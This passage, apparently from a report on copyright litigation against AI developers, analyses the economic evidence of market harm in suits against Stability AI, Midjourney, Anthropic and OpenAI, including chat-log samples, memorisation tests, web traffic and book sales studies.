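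However, several generative AI tools came out within months of each other in 2022. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in July, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August, and OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL-E 2 in late September. NovelAI's generator followed five days later, DeviantArt's in November, and ChatGPT at the end of that month. A study built around any one of these dates picks up some of the effect of the others. This overlap matters a great deal in a case against one company, though it hardly matters when the question is whether image generators as a whole hurt illustrators.

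The larger limitation is that these studies can't separate the effect of training on copyrighted pictures from the effect of the generator as a whole. NovelAI's generator gave the public a cheap, fast way to draw anime characters, and the 10.1 percent fall in uploads after its launch reflects everything about it, including speed and price. No similar generator trained without copyrighted pictures launched on another date to provide a comparison. Goldberg and Lam's design has the same problem because their labels identify AI images but not the model that made them. A seller using a fully licensed generator would have taken sales from photographers in the same way.

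Goldberg told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI comes down to whether AI output substitutes for the human work that went into it. His study is strong evidence that it can. But a court that follows Chhabria would also ask how much of the substitution depends on the copying.

Kim and colleagues' comparison of franchises comes closest to measuring the effect of the copying. They suggest that AI images were more common in some franchises partly because more training images existed, and less common where owners, such as Disney, enforce their copyrights strictly. If an economist could find franchises that developers had left out of training for legal reasons, comparing artists' losses in those franchises with losses in equally popular ones that developers had included would approximate the effect of the copying. The study does not do this,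 and popularity, enforcement and the supply of specialised models all vary together in its data.

### Andersen and the other image suits

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the first copyright class action against makers of image generators. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), Sarah Andersen and two other artists alleged that people were already selling AI images in particular artists' styles and depriving those artists of commissions. Eight artists are now suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in the Northern District of California. They also claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, that Midjourney imitated their distinctive styles and misled people about whether they endorsed it. Evidence that style imitation reduces artists' commissions might support the Lanham Act claim better than the copyright claim, since copyright does not protect style.

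Judge William Orrick has not yet had to consider the economics. Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, and he will hear the motions for class certification and summary judgment together on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has not set a trial date.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros ordered Stability AI to answer the artists' request for a list of its business customers, agreeing that it was relevant to fair use and to market harm, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Cisneros grants Sarah Andersen’s discovery request* (2026) reports. An economist could use such a list to test whether those firms spent less on illustrators and stock images after they became customers, compared with similar firms that did not become customers.

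Technical evidence has been harder for the artists to obtain. In June 2025 Cisneros denied them access to Midjourney's training data from outside LAION, a public collection of links to images on the web. She ruled that the data was not relevant to their claims as they then stood, but left them free to ask again if they could explain how its content bore on fair use. To estimate how much worse Midjourney's generator would be without copyrighted art, an expert would need to know what else it was trained on. The artists said in the parties' January 2026 *Joint Case Management Statement* that they had also had trouble finding a machine learning expert willing to testify. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, Orrick (2025) had upheld a ruling that kept the defendants' most confidential material from Ben Zhao, an academic who had released tools to disrupt image generators, though Zhao may still testify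 without it.

Good evidence of lost commissions could also weaken the artists' case for a class action. They say the millions of members of their proposed class have all suffered similar injuries, and the defendants reply that individual differences will predominate. On Pixiv, the busiest illustrators cut back while the less productive half posted more, and a defendant could cite that pattern to argue that the class has no common injury. If the experts report averages, it is easier to defend both market-wide evidence on fair use and the claim of a shared injury, but averages do not show who lost the work. The artists seek statutory damages, so they do not need to prove each lost job to collect.

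The other image suits concern licences and characters more than commissions. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, is suing Stability AI in California, and its case is the closest match for Goldberg and Lam's study. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) set a deadline of 30 October 2026 for opening expert reports and a trial for January 2028. EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over about 104,000 licensed photographs of cars. Three of the defendants asked the court in October 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Goldberg and Lam's results would not transfer easily to EVOX, because pictures of real cars show brands and the site in their study kept AI out of branded pictures.

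Disney is suing Midjourney over images of its characters, which raises the question of whether the generated images substitute directly for Disney's own. The judge refused to make Disney disclose prompts that had failed to produce the images in its complaint, according to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). Relevant evidence of market harm would include Disney's losses and ways Midjourney's use might "kill demand for the original".

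As of early December 2026, no American court is known to have admitted or relied on a study of image markets or freelance work in a fair use ruling. The closest case was *Kadrey*, where Spulber's report to Judge Chhabria included the Upwork figure, but it did not help the plaintiffs.

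## Concord v. Anthropic: song lyrics

A chatbot can fit a whole song lyric into one answer, so direct substitution is easier to imagine for lyrics than for novels. Universal, Concord and ABKCO, which publish songs recorded by artists such as Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones, sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to 500 songs, later 499. They rely on all three theories of harm, alleging that Anthropic trained Claude on the lyrics, that Claude repeated them to users, and that Claude writes new lyrics that compete with them.

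Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California has considered their forecasts twice. In March 2025 she refused to stop the training before trial, and in October 2026 she heard both sides' motions for summary judgment.

### Harm that money cannot repair

A preliminary injunction is an order that stops a defendant's conduct before trial. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not fix. A small shop that would go bankrupt before the trial has a strong claim, but a company losing licence fees usually has a weak one because the court can order the defendant to pay them afterwards.

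The publishers first asked for an injunction in Tennessee in November 2023, and again in August 2024 after the case moved to California. Their economist, Michael Smith, argued that lyrics in Claude's answers reduce demand for licences and weaken the publishers in negotiations. Opposing the injunction, Anthropic (2024) argued in its brief that Smith cited no data, studies or financial reports and did not say that licence fees had fallen since Claude's release. Smith filed a further declaration with the publishers' reply and attached internal Anthropic emails, according to Justia's docket, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024).

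Hall, one of Anthropic's two experts on these questions, said that standard economic models could value any lost fees by looking at comparable licences. The other, Steven Peterson, said that a general-purpose model needs trillions of tokens of text, far too much for a working licensing market. These opinions conflict somewhat, because it is hard to price a training licence by comparison if no market for such licences can exist. Anthropic avoided the problem by pointing to statutory damages, which do not require a market price.

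To show market harm under fair use, the publishers needed a real market for training licences. But if other developers were buying such licences, a court could use the prices to calculate damages, so the harm would not be irreparable, which the publishers had to show to get an injunction. Judge Lee made this point against them and noted that, on their own evidence, the market had grown during the lawsuit, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reports.

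She also found little evidence that training had caused any harm, according to the extracts in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025). The publishers had not identified any deal they had lost or licence they had renegotiated on worse terms. Companies that license lyrics for websites "provide entirely different services and do not compete with Claude". In their declarations, the publishers called the training damaging but did not explain how it had affected their talks with other AI developers. The judge also objected to the scope of the order they wanted, which could have covered hundreds of thousands of songs, including future ones.

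The absence of a lost deal does not rule out market harm. If a lyrics site renews its licence at the same $1 million a year, but would have paid $1.1 million if chatbots did not supply lyrics, the publisher loses $100,000 a year without losing a deal or accepting worse terms. However, the publishers had to prove their harm at this stage, and comparing their fees with what they would otherwise have received requires the kind of data that Smith, by Anthropic's account, did not supply.

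The evidence was also thin because the publishers had already won the stronger half of their request. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement requiring Anthropic to keep its guardrails, which stop Claude from reproducing the publishers' lyrics. That left Judge Lee to consider only training, while most of the harm to reputation that the publishers described came from Claude's answers.

### Four markets

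The court's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction in 2025 is weak evidence of who should win on fair use. Anthropic has to prove that defence, the publishers no longer have to show that the harm is irreparable, and the judge must consider what would happen if everyone used lyrics as Anthropic did.

In March 2026 the publishers moved for partial summary judgment. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes harm in four markets. Anthropic filed its own motion in April. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) and Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) summarise it.

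| Market | The publishers' claim | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed lyric sites and apps, such as Genius and Spotify | Claude answers the same lookups, so licences lose value | The publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs, and Anthropic has strengthened its guardrails |
| Remixes, karaoke, greeting cards and other derivative uses | Claude mixes their lyrics with other text without a licence | Whoever writes the prompt is responsible for the copying |
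| New songs | AI-written lyrics take work and royalties from human songwriters | Fair use is about substitution, not competition, and Universal has told investors that the effect is not material |
| Licences for AI training | AI companies including Udio and Klay Vision have taken licences | The publishers cannot claim a market for training licences |

For the first market, the publishers report that Claude produced verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs when their investigators asked for them. The linguist Robert Leonard compared the texts and confirmed the overlap. This is good evidence that Claude could replace a lyrics site, but it doesn't show how often anyone used it that way.

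Records of Claude conversations can help courts estimate market harm. In March 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of prompts and answers from September 2023 to March 2024. When searching for song titles, Anthropic wanted to count only conversations in which the title appeared within five words of "lyrics", while the publishers wanted to count any conversation containing both. The judge set the limit at 20 words. Any such search will miss conversations in which a user pastes in half a verse and asks for the rest.

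Lyric requests are probably rare, so the sample has to be large. If 100,000 conversations included 20 in which Claude supplied a lyric, the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 31 per 100,000. An economist would then need to know how much each answer cost the publishers. People mostly read lyrics online for free, so a lost visit might cost a publisher a tenth of a cent in licence income. At that invented rate, ten million lyric answers a year would cost the publishers $10,000. The estimate could be much larger under the test of widespread conduct, because if every chatbot supplied every lyric and people stopped visiting lyric sites, the publishers could lose nearly all their income from those sites.

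### What a lyric is worth to Claude

The publishers' licences with Udio and Klay Vision are better evidence of a market than they had in the first round. The Recording Industry Association of America's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that a workable market already exists and that this removes the danger of circularity. But Udio and Klay Vision make music with AI, so songs are their main raw material. Udio's deal with Universal also came with a lawsuit settlement. Neither licence shows what a company would pay to include lyrics in the training data of a general-purpose chatbot.

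The Association of American Publishers and its allies cite a forecast that the market for AI training datasets will grow from $2.62 billion in 2024 to $18.47 billion in 2034. The forecast attributes part of the growth to e-commerce, so it evidently covers much more than copyright licences and can't be used to estimate the price of a lyric.

Anthropic says that the publishers' lyrics were an infinitesimal part of its training data, and a rough calculation supports this. If each of the 499 lyrics has about 400 tokens, together they have about 200,000, which is one ten-millionth of a training set of two trillion tokens. However, popular lyrics appear on many websites, so the model may have seen each one repeatedly.

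The publishers respond that if Anthropic has no particular need for their lyrics, it has no justification for copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). This argument may help them on the first fair use factor, but it weakens their claim about new songs, because if Claude would write equally good lyrics without training on theirs, the copying has not caused the competition.

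The law firm Pryor Cashman, in a brief for music groups, attributed the harm to songs that could not have been generated without the copying. That is the right comparison, but it needs evidence. An expert could train two smaller models, one with copyrighted lyrics and one without, and ask listeners which writes better songs. Under the widespread-conduct test, the second model's training data would exclude every lyric still under copyright, not just the 499, but would still include hymns, folk songs, poetry and early popular songs.

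The publishers' example of a lost job is an advertiser who has Claude write a jingle instead of paying a songwriter. As with illustrators, a lost commission does not obviously harm an existing work. The example would be stronger if the advertiser had planned to license one of the publishers' songs.

### How limits on output change the forecast

The guardrails greatly reduce the harm from Claude supplying lyrics but barely affect the other kinds of harm. In an invented example, a publisher without the protection of guardrails would lose $200,000 a year because Claude supplies its lyrics, $100,000 to competition from new AI-written songs, and $300,000 in unpaid training fees, and the guardrails block 95 percent of the copied lyrics.

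| Theories of harm the judge counts | Loss without guardrails | Loss with guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct substitution only | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Direct substitution and market dilution | $300,000 | $110,000 |
| All three | $600,000 | $410,000 |

The first row follows Judge Alsup's approach in *Bartz*, and the second follows Judge Chhabria's in *Kadrey*. Effective guardrails nearly eliminate the harm if a judge counts only direct substitution, but leave about two-thirds of it if the judge accepts all three theories.

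The forecast also depends on whether the judge assumes other developers would train with or without such guardrails. The publishers describe the guardrails as an afterthought. Anthropic says it always had some and strengthened them after the lawsuit began. An early exchange partly supports Anthropic, since Claude refused on copyright grounds to provide the words to "I Will Survive". But the publishers still got lyrics out of Claude, so the early guardrails evidently didn't always work. The strengthened guardrails are a fair guide to future harm from Claude, but they can't undo past copying, and other developers may not adopt them.

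Guardrails also affect which licences are comparable. They stop Claude from displaying the lyrics, so fees from deals that include display rights would overstate what Anthropic owes.

### Sixty thousand songs a day

The publishers' evidence of market dilution includes figures from music streaming, where AI-generated tracks share a royalty pool with human-made ones. They cite Deezer, a French streaming service that was receiving more than 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day, although those tracks drew only about 3 percent of streams.

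By October 2026, uploads of AI tracks had risen to nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026). They still made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85 percent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, usually meaning that software rather than a listener had played them.

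Uploads rose by half without any visible rise in listening, which is a good reason not to use them to measure lost income. A track that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool. Upload counts reflect how little it now costs to make a song, and people who run fake plays have a reason to spread them over thousands of tracks.

The share of plays is much more informative, and it is more useful for streaming than the equivalent figure is for books. A book sold to someone who would otherwise have bought nothing doesn't reduce other authors' income, but an extra play reduces everyone else's share of a fixed royalty pool even if it replaces no other play. For example, if a $1 million pool would pay one cent per play for 100 million plays of human-made songs, adding plays of AI-generated songs would lower that rate.

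| What happens | Plays of human-made songs | AI plays the service pays for | Paid to human-made songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tracks replace human-made ones | 97 million | 3 million | $970,000 |
| People play AI tracks in addition | 100 million | 3 million | $971,000 |
| As above, but the service refuses to pay for the 85 percent that are fake | 100 million | 0.45 million | $995,500 |

The loss is about 3 percent whether or not listeners switched, so an economist hardly needs a diversion ratio unless AI music enlarges the royalty pool by attracting new subscribers. Most of that loss comes from fraudulent plays rather than competition, and it falls to less than half a percent if the service catches them.

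Even the smaller figure would overstate the harm from copying lyrics, because some AI tracks are instrumentals and others have lyrics that a person wrote. Anthropic's models write text, so other companies' tools made the recordings on Deezer, and nobody has reported how many use lyrics by Claude or a similar chatbot. However, Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks, so its count would miss songs in which a person sings Claude's lyrics. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and they may do better on services that don't. The publishers point to AI songs that have reached the charts.

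Universal weakened its own argument in March 2026, the month it filed the motion, by telling investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. Anthropic quoted the remark in its brief. The remark is consistent with the Deezer figures, and a company has good reason to be careful about what it tells investors. But Universal's catalogue is full of famous songs, which are probably less exposed to AI competition than the work of new songwriters.

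The publishers reply that they only need to show that harm is likely if the conduct becomes widespread. They state the test correctly, but the conduct is already fairly widespread. Anthropic said in 2024 that many other developers had trained on the same public web text, including these lyrics. Current royalties are therefore a better guide to market harm than early sales figures usually are, although they can't show what effect better models will have.

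### The October hearings

On 21 October 2026 Judge Lee appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use. She said AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a second hearing, on a Friday soon afterwards, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

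Those categories largely determine which economic evidence matters. An exact copy of a lyric can replace a visit to a licensed site. A mash-up might replace a licensed remix, or it might replace nothing. A new lyric can harm the publishers only through dilution, and computer code can't compete with their songs. If Judge Lee sorts the outputs this way, she could reach a different conclusion about each category.

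Universal's remark to investors that dilution is not material may matter more to the publishers' motion than to Anthropic's. The publishers need to show that no reasonable jury could find for Anthropic on fair use, and such a remark from a plaintiff makes that harder. Anthropic needs more than the remark to win its own motion, because it has to prove its defence and the remark concerns only present revenue.

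Judge Lee had apparently not ruled on either motion by early December 2026. In early November a federal judge in California dismissed the publishers' separate suit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend it, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

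## The OpenAI cases: chat logs, expert reports and an excluded study

The lawsuits against OpenAI in New York involve almost every kind of evidence from the earlier cases: chat logs, tests of what the models repeat, studies of web traffic and book sales, and signed licences. Until October 2026, the authors also relied on the Amazon study of AI-written novels.

The Authors Guild and a group of novelists sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued it and its partner Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a federal judicial panel sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). The news plaintiffs are *The Times*, the Daily News newspapers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. They assert rights in 10.8 million works,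 according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Thirteen authors, including John Grisham, George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, are among the book plaintiffs and want to represent a much larger class of writers.

The seven models at issue range from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o mini (2024). OpenAI has since released newer models, so even the best evidence in these cases is about older products.

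In September 2026 the plaintiffs and the defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. Final replies were due on 6 November, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Stein had apparently not ruled by early December.

### Who gets to search the conversations

The publishers first argued about deleted ChatGPT conversations. In May 2025 their lawyers, Lieberman, Crosby and Topic (2025), complained to the court that OpenAI had destroyed records of ChatGPT's output. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all such output. Judge Stein refused to reconsider the order in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were using the model to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve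 User Data* (2025).

The next dispute was over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample, with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026, according to a Bloomberg Law report quoted by Currier (2026). The order mattered for the economic evidence as well as for privacy, because if OpenAI had chosen the search terms, the publishers could not have looked for answers that used an article without repeating its words.

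In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) disputed the publishers' claim, based on a research paper, that 14 to 24 percent of the logs were relevant to their case. That would be 2.8 to 4.8 million conversations in the sample. OpenAI's expert later searched the same sample for passages copied word for word from the publishers' articles and found 24 such passages.

### Twenty-four in 20 million

That count comes from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its motion in the news cases. OpenAI said publicly in November 2025 that the sample was a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The precision of an estimate from a random sample depends mainly on the number of matches, not on the share of all conversations sampled. With 24 matches, the true rate was probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million conversations.

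A very low rate can still produce many copies, because ChatGPT has over a billion users. If they hold 500 million conversations a day, then at 1.2 matches per million, ChatGPT would repeat some of the publishers' text 600 times a day, or about 219,000 times a year. But if each repetition deprived a publisher of one visit worth five cents, the five publishers together would lose about $11,000 a year. Even this estimate is probably too high, since the longest passages OpenAI reports from this evidence had 29 and 43 words, and few readers would accept two sentences in place of an article.

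OpenAI's brief also gives the rates that the publishers' own experts found, and OpenAI (2026) gives the rates that the authors' experts found in the book cases.

| Who searched | Whose works | Matches per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | All news plaintiffs | 1.2 |
| The publishers' experts | *The Times* and the Daily News papers | 1.1 |
| The publishers' experts | Ziff Davis | 0.2 |
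| The publishers' experts | Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 |
| The publishers' experts | The Intercept | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's expert | Book authors | 0.7 |
| The authors' side | Book authors | 0.3 |

The rows are not fully comparable. The authors' side found 31 matches in a larger sample of 108 million conversations. The Intercept's rate would amount to less than half a conversation in a sample of 20 million, so its expert must have used a larger sample or counted something other than conversations. But neither side found a rate much above one in a million, which is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely copied the plaintiffs' text for its users.

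OpenAI says that the longest of its 14 matches had 122 words and that none exceeded 0.017 percent of a book. One of these figures looks wrong, because 122 words would be that small a share only of a book with more than 700,000 words, over twice the length of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The possible error hardly matters, because 122 words are a tiny part of any novel.

### What the sample can and cannot show

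Deleted conversations could make the rate look too low. If users deleted a tenth of their ordinary conversations but half of those in which they got copied articles, the true rate would be about 2.2 per million instead of 1.2. The publishers would need a much larger bias. For the true rate to be one conversation in a thousand, users would have had to delete nearly all the conversations that contained copied text and very few of the others.

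The dates are a bigger limitation. The sample ends in November 2024, before OpenAI made web search available to all free ChatGPT users, so it provides little evidence of how people have used ChatGPT to look up news since then.

The rate also reflects OpenAI's safeguards. The company removes duplicate text from its training data, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted passages, and runs a filter that blocks passages its tests found the models likely to repeat. It improved the refusals throughout 2023 and 2024, so a single rate combines periods of weaker and stronger refusals. Monthly rates would be more useful, but 24 matches over two years are too few to calculate them. As with Claude and song lyrics, a court that asks about widespread conduct must also decide whether to assume that other developers would install similar safeguards.

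Each side also tried to make the models repeat articles. OpenAI's expert wrote prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. This is weaker evidence than the 24 matches, because a test of that size could miss a rate as high as one answer in 23,000. He then used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each of the plaintiffs' outlets, and recovered 2.3 percent of their content on average.

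Experts for *The Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts and versions of the models that are unavailable to the public. According to OpenAI, they recovered text from fewer than 2.6 percent of those publishers' works, and less than 4.4 percent of each of those works on average. For 1,000-word articles, that is an average of fewer than 44 words each. For a publisher with ten million articles, however, 2.6 percent would mean that the models had memorised text from up to 260,000 of them.

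Tests with adversarial prompts help show what a model has stored, which may matter for whether the model itself contains copies. Lost sales depend on what readers received, which the logs show.

The authors' expert recovered more from one book, *A Game of Thrones*. He used 5.3 million prompts, most of which gave the models a passage and told them to continue it, and got 1,899 consecutive words, or 0.6 percent of the novel. OpenAI points out that Amazon gives the same passage away in its free sample. Because the sample is free, the passage probably appears on many websites, which would explain why the model had memorised it.

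### Answers that replace a visit

A search for identical text misses summaries, paraphrases and any answer that tells readers enough to keep them from opening the article. The publishers' experts say ChatGPT substitutes for news because it satisfies demand for information. *The Times*'s *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) calls ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot "substitutive products" that exploit the newspaper's investment in journalism.

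Lost visits could far outnumber verbatim matches. If users asked about the news in 1 percent of the 20 million conversations, and one in ten of those conversations replaced a visit to a plaintiff's site, the sample would represent 20,000 lost visits, more than 800 for each verbatim match.

OpenAI responds mainly with a legal argument, relying on the *Google* ruling that losses from supplying facts do not count. Stein himself ruled in 2025 that a summary does not infringe when it shares only facts and ideas with an article. On that reasoning, most of the 20,000 visits would not count as market harm, no matter how much advertising they would have carried.

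The reasoning fits some answers better than others. An answer about when a museum opens gives only a fact, but a summary of a 6,000-word investigation may also reproduce the reporter's selection and ordering of facts, which copyright can protect. To estimate how common each kind of answer is, an expert could have trained readers sort a few thousand randomly chosen conversations about news from the logs into bare facts, loose summaries and close paraphrases. The court could then apply its legal rule to each group instead of choosing between 24 conversations and several million.

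The publishers argued in their October brief that the companies envisage a world where they can freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. But the answers most likely to replace a visit to a publisher's site come from a separate OpenAI feature called Browse, which looks up web pages when a user asks a question, extracts what seems relevant and writes an answer with links. The publishers' motion covers only training. In its opposition, OpenAI accused them of confusing training with Browse, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

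The distinction is fair, and it also applies to the evidence of harm. A model trained only on old articles can't report this morning's news, so any visits lost to answers about current news are due to Browse. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, made the same distinction. According to Rijo, it said in its brief that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

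OpenAI says that in over 96 percent of the alleged instances of copying by Browse, it received only a search result with a short snippet and never requested the page. It also says that publishers could have blocked its software. *The Times* took nearly a year to do so and added a stricter block in April 2024, while The Intercept blocked it in January 2024. An economist could compare visits to each site before and after its block with visits to sites that had not blocked OpenAI. Blocking could raise or lower visits, because it stops ChatGPT from using a publisher's pages but also removes the links that send readers to them.

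### Traffic, subscribers and revenue

OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb to test whether people visit the publishers' sites less once they start using ChatGPT. He used data on individual users and found no impact. For The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which had too little data of that kind, he analysed total web traffic and again found none.

Data on individuals are clearly better than the before-and-after comparisons in earlier cases, because people who started using ChatGPT can be compared with similar people who did not. A quiet news season would affect both groups alike.

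Such a study can still mislead because people choose when to start using ChatGPT, and some may do so when a new job or a big news event makes them look up more of everything. A rise in their news reading could then hide visits lost to ChatGPT. The comparison group may also have been getting AI answers from other companies, which would reduce visits in both groups. OpenAI's brief gives no margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether Goldfarb ruled out a loss as small as 1 percent or only one as large as 10 percent.

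Total visits are also a poor measure of harm to the works in the case. Over 95 percent of the *Times* works at issue date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981. OpenAI argues that this is a reason to expect no harm, because a 1975 article does not compete with today's news. But the works' age also means that Goldfarb's method could miss harm to the archive. If old articles brought 2 percent of visits and ChatGPT took a quarter of those, total traffic would fall by only half a percent.

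Goldfarb's comparison with a world without ChatGPT strengthens his finding of no harm. If ChatGPT as a whole takes away no visits, the part of its ability that comes from copied articles probably takes away none either, which helps the defendant. In a study that found harm, the same comparison would be a serious weakness because it would overstate the effect of the copying.

The publishers criticised Goldfarb's work but, according to OpenAI, offered no empirical analysis of ChatGPT's effect on their traffic. The public version of OpenAI's brief redacts what one of the publishers' experts said about traffic changes at *The Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis.

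The best-known independent evidence concerns Google, which places AI summaries above its search results. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of their visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. This gap is some evidence that AI answers replace visits to websites, but it overstates the summaries' effect if they appear mostly for simple questions that need no click. The study also covered websites of all kinds, and it is more useful to a court for assessing tools like Browse than for assessing training.

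OpenAI also offers evidence that the publishers are doing well. *The Times*'s revenue has grown since ChatGPT's release, and its subscriptions passed 12 million in 2025. Ziff Davis's revenue rose 3.5 percent that year, and its annual report did not list generative AI as a material risk. As in *Hachette*, rising revenue is weak evidence that nothing was lost, especially for *The Times*, whose subscriptions also cover games and recipes. The omission from Ziff Davis's report is somewhat better evidence, because a listed company can get into trouble for hiding a serious threat from investors.

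### Leonard's study of book sales

In September 2025 OpenAI asked the court to make the authors produce documents behind their claim that ChatGPT had changed financial trends in the book industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Authors Must Show Industry Harm Evidence in AI Suit* (2025). A year later it offered its own study by the economist Gregory Leonard, who did three things:

- He looked at the sales of the authors' books after OpenAI launched its products and found no systematic decline in the trend.
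- He examined the prices of some of the books and found no statistically significant effect.
- He compared the sales of more than 100 of the books with those of a control group that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no statistically significant difference.

This study is better than the one Meta offered in *Kadrey*. It uses sales, whereas Meta's economist, according to the plaintiffs, used ranks, and its control group comes from outside the training data. It also tests prices, which matters because publishers could have kept up their sales by charging less.

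This comparison, like any between books inside and outside the training data, can test direct substitution but reveals little about market dilution. It is also hard to be sure that OpenAI never trained on the control books. OpenAI concedes that some or all of the plaintiffs' books, or portions of them, appear on public websites that it used for training. The same may be true of the control books, even if they were missing from the pirated collections. The plaintiffs say that in the summer of 2022 OpenAI deleted the files it had obtained from Library Genesis, the main pirate library in the case.

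Leonard left out about half of the 212 books, partly because some had sold too few copies. This is statistically reasonable because sales of obscure books fluctuate. But a book that sells little may be more exposed to AI competition than a Grisham bestseller, so the study may exclude some of the titles most likely to show harm. The remaining books are mostly by famous authors, whom Judge Chhabria expected AI to affect least.

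According to OpenAI, the authors offered no sales analysis of their own in reply and admitted in testimony that they knew of no particular lost sales. That testimony proves little, because an author would not normally know when a reader bought something else instead.

### What the authors offered

The *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) in Authors Guild argues that the authors don't need sales figures, because the Second Circuit's decision in *Hachette* allowed judges to infer market harm by logic. That decision binds Stein, who sits in New York, but not Chhabria, who sits in California and refused to extend its reasoning to AI training. Stein could still distinguish *Hachette*, because the Internet Archive gave readers whole books and the court did not find its use transformative.

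Much of the authors' evidence concerns what OpenAI expected and intended. Tarun Gogineni, who led its work on writing quality, called the displacement of authors "acceptable economic disruption". In 2025 he posted that his mission was for GPT models to write the last two books of Martin's unfinished series. If ChatGPT wrote a convincing ending, it would compete with books that readers have awaited for years. A sequel with Martin's characters would also probably infringe his copyright, so the harm would go beyond dilution. The post is unusually specific about Gogineni's aim, but it isn't evidence of lost sales.

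The authors also need to connect the competition to the copying. Under the first fair use factor, they say that OpenAI did not need their books, because it could have built a model that writes code or recommends a park without *A Game of Thrones*. Under the fourth, they say that the models can displace authors because they were trained on such books. Both claims can be true if novels matter little for most of what ChatGPT does but a great deal for writing fiction, which is a technical claim that needs testing.

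The seven models provide a crude test of how much Library Genesis mattered. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the collection, but none of the five later models. The later models are generally better writers, so the collection was evidently not essential. This doesn't settle the question, though, because OpenAI changed much else between versions and the later models may have learned from the same books on other websites. Missing records might make a better test harder to run. In July 2026 the news publishers asked Stein to punish OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data (The New York Times, *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions*, 2026).

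As evidence of licensing harm, the paper cites more than 120 publicly disclosed agreements between AI companies and content owners, and well over $1 billion that AI companies have spent on licences for books or compensation for past use. The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* could account for most or all of that sum, and it gave Anthropic no right to train on anything in future, so the number of agreements is better evidence of a market than the total spent. The Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licences decided the fourth factor in *Texaco*, now offers AI licences.

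### The study the authors gave up

The authors' September brief also cited research on AI-written books, including a paper that found a "depressive effect" on sales of human-written books as AI titles reached the top of the market. The description matches the Amazon study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and their colleagues, which reported falling revenue per human-written novel. Tuhin Chakrabarty was an expert for the authors.

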